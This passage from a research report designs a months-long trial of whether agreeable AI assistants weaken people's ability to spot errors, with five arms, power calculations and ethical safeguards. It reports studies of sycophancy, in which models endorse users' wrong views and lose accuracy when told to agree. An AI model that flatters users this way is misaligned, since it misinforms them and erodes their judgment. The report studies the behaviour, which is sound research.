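| Main measure | Accuracy | d′² |
| Unaided test | 7 to 14 days after practice | At intervals during continuing use |

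Trattner's protocol better shows what people would have learned from practicing alone. But a few sessions can't displace much of the practice that built an experienced manager's skill, and a test after one or two weeks provides little evidence about lasting effects. Trattner recommends longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work.

If researchers report only accuracy, they can also miss a change in criterion, meaning how readily participants judge a claim to be false. But Trattner's tests include both true and false claims, so researchers could report hit and false-alarm rates from the same data.

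Gan and Gan's protocol follows people for longer and can estimate how quickly their skills fade. But it tests them while they are still using the checker in their ordinary work, so a low score might reflect a short-lived habit of relying on it, as may have happened with the Polish colonoscopists. The comparison also weakens over time, because every team has the checker by the end of a standard rollout.

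They say random timing would help separate lost skill from changes in effort, changes in the mix of cases, and general trends over time. Random timing should account for the case mix and general trends, but not for a fall in effort that the checker itself causes. Paying for accuracy on a random subset of the tests would help distinguish such a fall from lost skill.

Neither protocol varies how readily the assistant agrees with its users, so neither could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of having help.

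## A trial that would isolate the effect of agreement

Separating these two effects would take a study that randomizes how readily an assistant agrees, runs for weeks or months, and tests people's error detection with the assistant off. No study published by early December 2026 appears to do all three. Ibrahim and colleagues randomized agreement for three weeks but did not ask participants to find errors. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment in which people used a chatbot daily, but the researchers randomized the topic of conversation rather than agreement. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) covers a whole semester and includes a standardized test of critical thinking, but its assistant had instructions to question students rather than affirm them.

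This report proposes the trial below, which nobody has tried. Parts of its design come from several existing studies, and its sample sizes depend on assumptions that a pilot study would need to check.

### Agreeing with a wrong user also misinforms her

When an assistant agrees with a mistaken user, it also gives her false information. If she later misses more errors, either the agreement or the false information could be the cause. An assistant that made just as many mistakes regardless of her opinions might have had the same effect.

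Instructing a model to agree can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports a test in which a user repeatedly argued for wrong answers with different versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%. A trial of the first version against the last would compare a mostly accurate assistant with one that is nearly always wrong. The two tutors in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues also differed in accuracy whenever the student was mistaken.

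A trial could isolate the effect of agreement by adding an assistant that is wrong as often as the affirming one, but whose mistakes are unrelated to what the user thinks. Suppose the shop manager judges 100 plans and gets 80 right.

| | Affirming assistant | Error-matched assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She is right, and it agrees | 80 | 64 |
| She is right, and it wrongly disagrees | 0 | 16 |
| She is wrong, and it corrects her | 0 | 16 |
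| She is wrong, and it agrees | 20 | 4 |
| Total mistakes by the assistant | 20 | 20 |

Both assistants are right about 80 plans, but the affirming one makes all its mistakes where she has already made the same one.

For each plan, the researchers could prepare one correct explanation and one faulty one, and use the same pair for both assistants. The affirming assistant would give the faulty explanation to everyone who had misjudged the plan, and the error-matched assistant would give it to the same share of its own users, chosen at random. If 40% of people misjudge a plan, 40% of each group would get the faulty explanation. Matching the share on each plan would also keep the error-matched assistant from making more of its mistakes on easy plans, where users would notice them.

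### The five arms

Participants would review business plans from invented companies. Each would first record a leaning and a brief reason, to give the assistant an opinion to respond to. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of five groups.

| Arm | Response to the plan for a December price cut |
|---|---|
| Affirming | Mentions the Christmas season, but endorses whatever the user thinks of the plan |
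| Neutral | Mentions the Christmas season and gives no verdict |
| Challenging | Asks the user to defend her view against the strongest true objection, and gives no verdict |
| Error-matched | Gives a verdict that is wrong as often as the affirming assistant's, whatever the user thinks |
| No assistant | None; the user reviews the plan alone |

The affirming and neutral assistants mention the same facts, so a difference in their effects is less likely to come from one being more informative. This is realistic enough, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that agreeable chatbots still mention some opposing considerations.

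| Arms compared | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Affirming and error-matched | Whether an assistant's mistakes do more harm when they match the user's own |
| Affirming and neutral | The combined effect of agreement and the false verdicts that come with it |
| Error-matched and neutral | The effect of verdicts, some of them wrong, that ignore the user's view |
| Challenging and neutral | The effect of having to defend one's view |
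| Affirming and challenging | The effect of switching between the two styles, but not which of them caused it |
| Neutral and no assistant | The effect of having help that contains no verdict |
| Affirming and no assistant | The overall effect of adopting an affirming assistant |

The other three pairs are less useful. Two give the overall effect of adopting the challenging or the error-matched assistant, and the third compares two assistants that differ in too many ways.

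Comparing the affirming and error-matched arms comes closest to a pure test of agreement, but the error-matched assistant corrects 16 of the manager's 20 mistakes, so its users might do better because they learned from the corrections. The neutral assistant gives no corrective verdicts, so if the affirming group also did worse than the neutral group, a lack of correction could not explain the whole difference.

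People may also learn to distrust the error-matched assistant, because it sometimes contradicts them when they are right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people who worked with an overconfident AI raised their accuracy from 55% to 87% over 50 trials as they learned to correct for its bias. Giving participants little feedback should slow this learning. The researchers should also record how often people in each arm follow the advice.

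People given the neutral assistant could do better or worse than people given no assistant. Liu and colleagues found that people did worse after losing a chatbot, but *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss among 1,174 Argentine adults. Participants diagnosed a business problem with or without an assistant, then answered questions about it without one. Those who had used the assistant did no worse, and among people with less education, they did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). The questions partly tested memory, because they were about the problem participants had just worked on.

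### Seven months of practice and tests

| Time | Activity | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | None | 80 cases |
| Months 1 to 6 | 20 cases a week, reviewed as the arm requires | 20 cases a month |
| Month 7 | No practice and no assistant for anyone | 80 cases at the end |

The researchers would plant an error in half the cases in each test and rotate the cases between tests. They would give the final test a month after anyone last used the assistant.

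The monthly tests are short because tests also give people practice. Six tests of 80 cases would add 480 unaided reviews to the 520 or so that people do in their weekly sessions, which might prevent the loss the trial is meant to detect, whereas six tests of 20 cases add only 120. To measure any remaining effect, the trial would randomly excuse a quarter of each arm from the monthly tests, much as Trattner suggests for his immediate test. If those people did worse at the end than others in their arm, the monthly tests had helped the people who took them.

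The assistant must not change during the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-4o throughout. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also describes using a fixed model version, with the memory feature turned off. A developer might withdraw a model within seven months, so the safest choice is an open-weight model, which researchers can download and run themselves, although the assistant may seem dated by the time the results appear.

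Researchers also need to check that the assistants behave as planned with real users. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, students most often used the questioning assistant to confirm what they already thought. Each month, raters who do not know which arm each conversation came from should therefore read a sample and count how often each assistant agreed with the user and how often it was wrong.

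### What to measure

Participants would judge whether each test case was flawed and give the probability that their verdict was right. Researchers could then calculate d′, the criterion and calibration. For cases they called flawed, participants would also name the error and suggest a response, because the airline pilots who noticed faulty instruments often failed to act on what they noticed.

False confirmation should mostly affect mistakes that people already make. The researchers could use the first test to identify the kinds of error each person tends to miss, such as ignoring the season, then score those kinds separately at the end. The assistants cannot influence this classification because it is made before the trial. A broad test might miss such a narrow effect. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* gives a similar reason for finding no improvement, noting that standardized tests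 of critical thinking are deliberately insensitive to what a particular course teaches.

The trial needs a separate test of how well people find errors in their own work. Before the trial and again at the start of month 7, each participant would write a short plan from sales figures that contain several traps, such as a December peak. A few weeks later, they would review their own plan and another participant's. Experts would already have listed the errors in every plan, so the researchers could compare how many errors its writer found with how many the other participant found. People who plan well have fewer of their own errors to find, so the trial should also report how many errors each person made.

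### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people in the neutral arm find 60% of the seeded errors and people in the affirming arm find 55%. The number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s² + p(1 − p) ÷ m] ÷ D²

Here 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. D is the difference of 0.05, p is the average hit rate of 0.575, and m is the number of flawed cases each person judges. The standard deviation of people's true hit rates, s, is assumed to be 0.12. The part in square brackets adds the variation between people to the chance variation in each person's score on m cases.

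With 40 flawed cases, it comes to 0.0144 + 0.0061 = 0.0205, so n is about 130.

| Flawed cases per person | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 470 |
| 10 | 240 |
| 20 | 170 |
| 40 | 130 |
| 80 | 110 |

Adding flawed cases to the test greatly reduces the number of participants needed at first, but going beyond 40 reduces it only slightly. Even a test with unlimited cases would need about 90 people per arm, because people would still differ from one another. Detecting the same change through d′ would take more people, because d′ is also affected by chance variation in the false-alarm rate.

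Adjusting for baseline scores reduces the number of people needed because it accounts for some of the differences between them. If baseline and final scores have a correlation of r, the researchers can multiply n by 1 − r². With 40 flawed cases in both tests, r would be about 0.70 if nobody's true hit rate changed relative to anyone else's. Over seven months, however, some people will improve more than others. If the correlation between true hit rates at baseline and at the end is 0.8, r falls to about 0.56 and the trial needs 88 people per arm instead of 129. With only four flawed cases in each test, both scores would depend mostly on luck, and adjusting for baseline would barely reduce the number needed.

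The trial's two main comparisons are between the affirming and error-matched arms and between the affirming and neutral arms. Halving the permitted risk of a false positive for each comparison raises the required sample size to 107 per arm.

Dropout further raises the number of people the trial must recruit. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 84.3% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions in three weeks. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, only 37.1% of 1,182 participants returned after about a year. If 60% complete the seven months, the trial must recruit about 180 people per arm (107 ÷ 0.6), or 900 in total. If only 37% do, it needs more than 1,400.

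The true fall may also be smaller than 5 points. Five points is about 0.35 standard deviations of the test scores, whereas Liu and colleagues report a difference of 0.19 in their better-controlled fraction experiment. Detecting a difference of 0.19 would take about 3,000 recruits under the same assumptions.

### Other chatbots

People in every arm could use other chatbots. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), about a quarter of surveyed American adults and more than half of surveyed British adults report using AI daily.

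Some people also use AI when researchers tell them not to. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% of their control group did so during a task that took about 20 minutes. Their software saved each person's draft every minute. In 6% of the control group, the drafts contained direct traces of AI use, such as pasted pieces of a chatbot conversation. Another 7% had left the page and then added an unusually large block of text.

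If 30% of the neutral arm used an agreeable chatbot elsewhere and it affected them as much as the trial's affirming assistant would have, a 5-point difference would shrink to 3.5 points. Detecting the smaller difference would take about twice as many people.

Researchers could pay participants to avoid other assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, offered ChatGPT users $40 a week and blocked 36 AI sites in their browsers. Of those assigned to two weeks without AI who finished the study, 81% complied fully. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but relied on participants to report their use of other assistants outside the browser.

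Paying 900 people at this rate for seven months would cost more than $1 million. Blocking AI can also change where people go for help. In Zhao and colleagues' study, some participants took questions they would otherwise have asked an AI to friends, relatives or coworkers, who might also catch errors. If the trial blocks other assistants, it should block them in all five arms.

A cheaper version would block other assistants only during the practice sessions and tests, and record how much people used them the rest of the time. It would measure the effect of adding an affirming assistant to people's ordinary use of AI, and that effect is probably smaller. The block should include AI summaries in search results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* disabled these for its control group.

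The unaided tests need the strictest control, because secret help could hide a loss of skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), supervisors noted any student who opened a forbidden AI tool, and an exit survey asked students what they had used. Software can help detect AI use when nobody is supervising. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a text classifier flagged 6.1% of 1,500 participants as having written with AI, and the main persuasion effect remained after the researchers excluded them. In a long trial, excluding flagged participants should only be a secondary check, because Trattner warns that excluding people for what they do after the trial begins can change which groups the researchers are comparing.

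### People who leave one arm more than another

Participants in the challenging arm may drop out more often than those in the other arms. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, dropout did not differ significantly among the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots.

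Unequal dropout can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the affirming and challenging arms each start with 100 people who would find 58% of errors on average, and 20 people leave each arm for unrelated reasons. Another 15 people, who would have found only 45%, then leave the challenging arm because they dislike criticism. The average among the remaining 65 rises to 61%, so the challenging assistant would seem to have improved people's error detection by 3 points.

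Payments can cause unequal dropout too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 85.9% of people asked to give up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those asked to give it up for one day. The first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71, which may explain the gap. The trial should pay all five arms equally for taking the tests, rather than for using the assistant. It should keep testing people who stop using the assistant and analyze everyone in the arm they were assigned to.

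### Is it ethical to assign people to an affirming assistant?

For six months, some participants would use an assistant that the researchers expect to mislead them. The error-matched arm raises the same problem, because its assistant also gives explanations that the researchers know are false.

One argument for allowing this is that ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal. On one benchmark in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the model without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the most agreeable one. However, researchers still have a duty to their participants even when a commercial product carries a similar risk.

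The trial could reduce the harm by making its affirming assistant only as agreeable as an ordinary one, but the effect would then be harder to detect. On that benchmark, the gap between the affirming and accuracy-first versions would shrink from about 35 points to 17. If the effect on error detection shrank in proportion, the trial would need about four times as many people.

Other safeguards would have fewer drawbacks. The assistant should discuss only the invented companies and decline questions about health, money or relationships. The trial should not recruit people whose missed errors at work could injure someone. The researchers should tell everyone, before they agree to take part, that some of the assistants will endorse mistakes. This may make some participants more wary, but in the warning-label experiment a similar notice did little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

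An independent committee should review the monthly tests and stop any arm that falls too far behind the group without an assistant. With 100 people tested per arm, the margin of error on a difference in hit rates would be about 5.5 points, so the committee could reliably detect a gap of 10 points.

After the final test, participants should see every mistake that the assistant endorsed and practice with those kinds of error. Waiting until then leaves some people with false beliefs for months. Trattner argues that researchers should not delay a necessary correction just to protect their results. If the committee decides that people need a correction sooner, participants in every arm should receive it at the same time, and the researchers should treat it as part of what they are testing.

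### What different results would mean

A group's low final score shows lost skill only if the group scored higher at baseline on equally hard cases. In the table, two groups count as equal only if they pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The planned 107 people per arm would probably be enough to pass that test if the groups did not differ.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The affirming group has a lower d′ than the neutral and error-matched groups, mainly on kinds of error its members missed at baseline | Agreement entrenched people's own mistakes |
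| The affirming and error-matched groups are both below the neutral group by similar amounts | False information did the damage, whether or not it matched the user's view |
| All four groups with an assistant are below the group without one by similar amounts | Having help displaced practice, and agreement made little difference |
| The affirming group has the same d′ as the neutral group but a higher criterion | Approval made people less willing to object, and telling them how common errors are may help |
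| The affirming group is more confident than the neutral group but no more accurate | Approval caused overconfidence without weakening error detection |
| The affirming group is behind in the monthly tests but not in the final one | People had stopped making an effort, or a loss of skill was temporary |
| The affirming group is behind only when reviewing its own plans | People examined their own work less critically but could still find other people's errors |
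| The error-matched group is above the neutral group | Corrections or obvious mistakes by the assistant improved people's checking, so a gap between the error-matched and affirming groups does not show that agreement did harm |
| The challenging group is above the neutral group, and the affirming group equals the neutral group | Having to defend a view improved error detection, and agreement did no measurable harm |
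| All five groups are equal | Six months with any of these assistants changed error detection on this task by less than 5 points |
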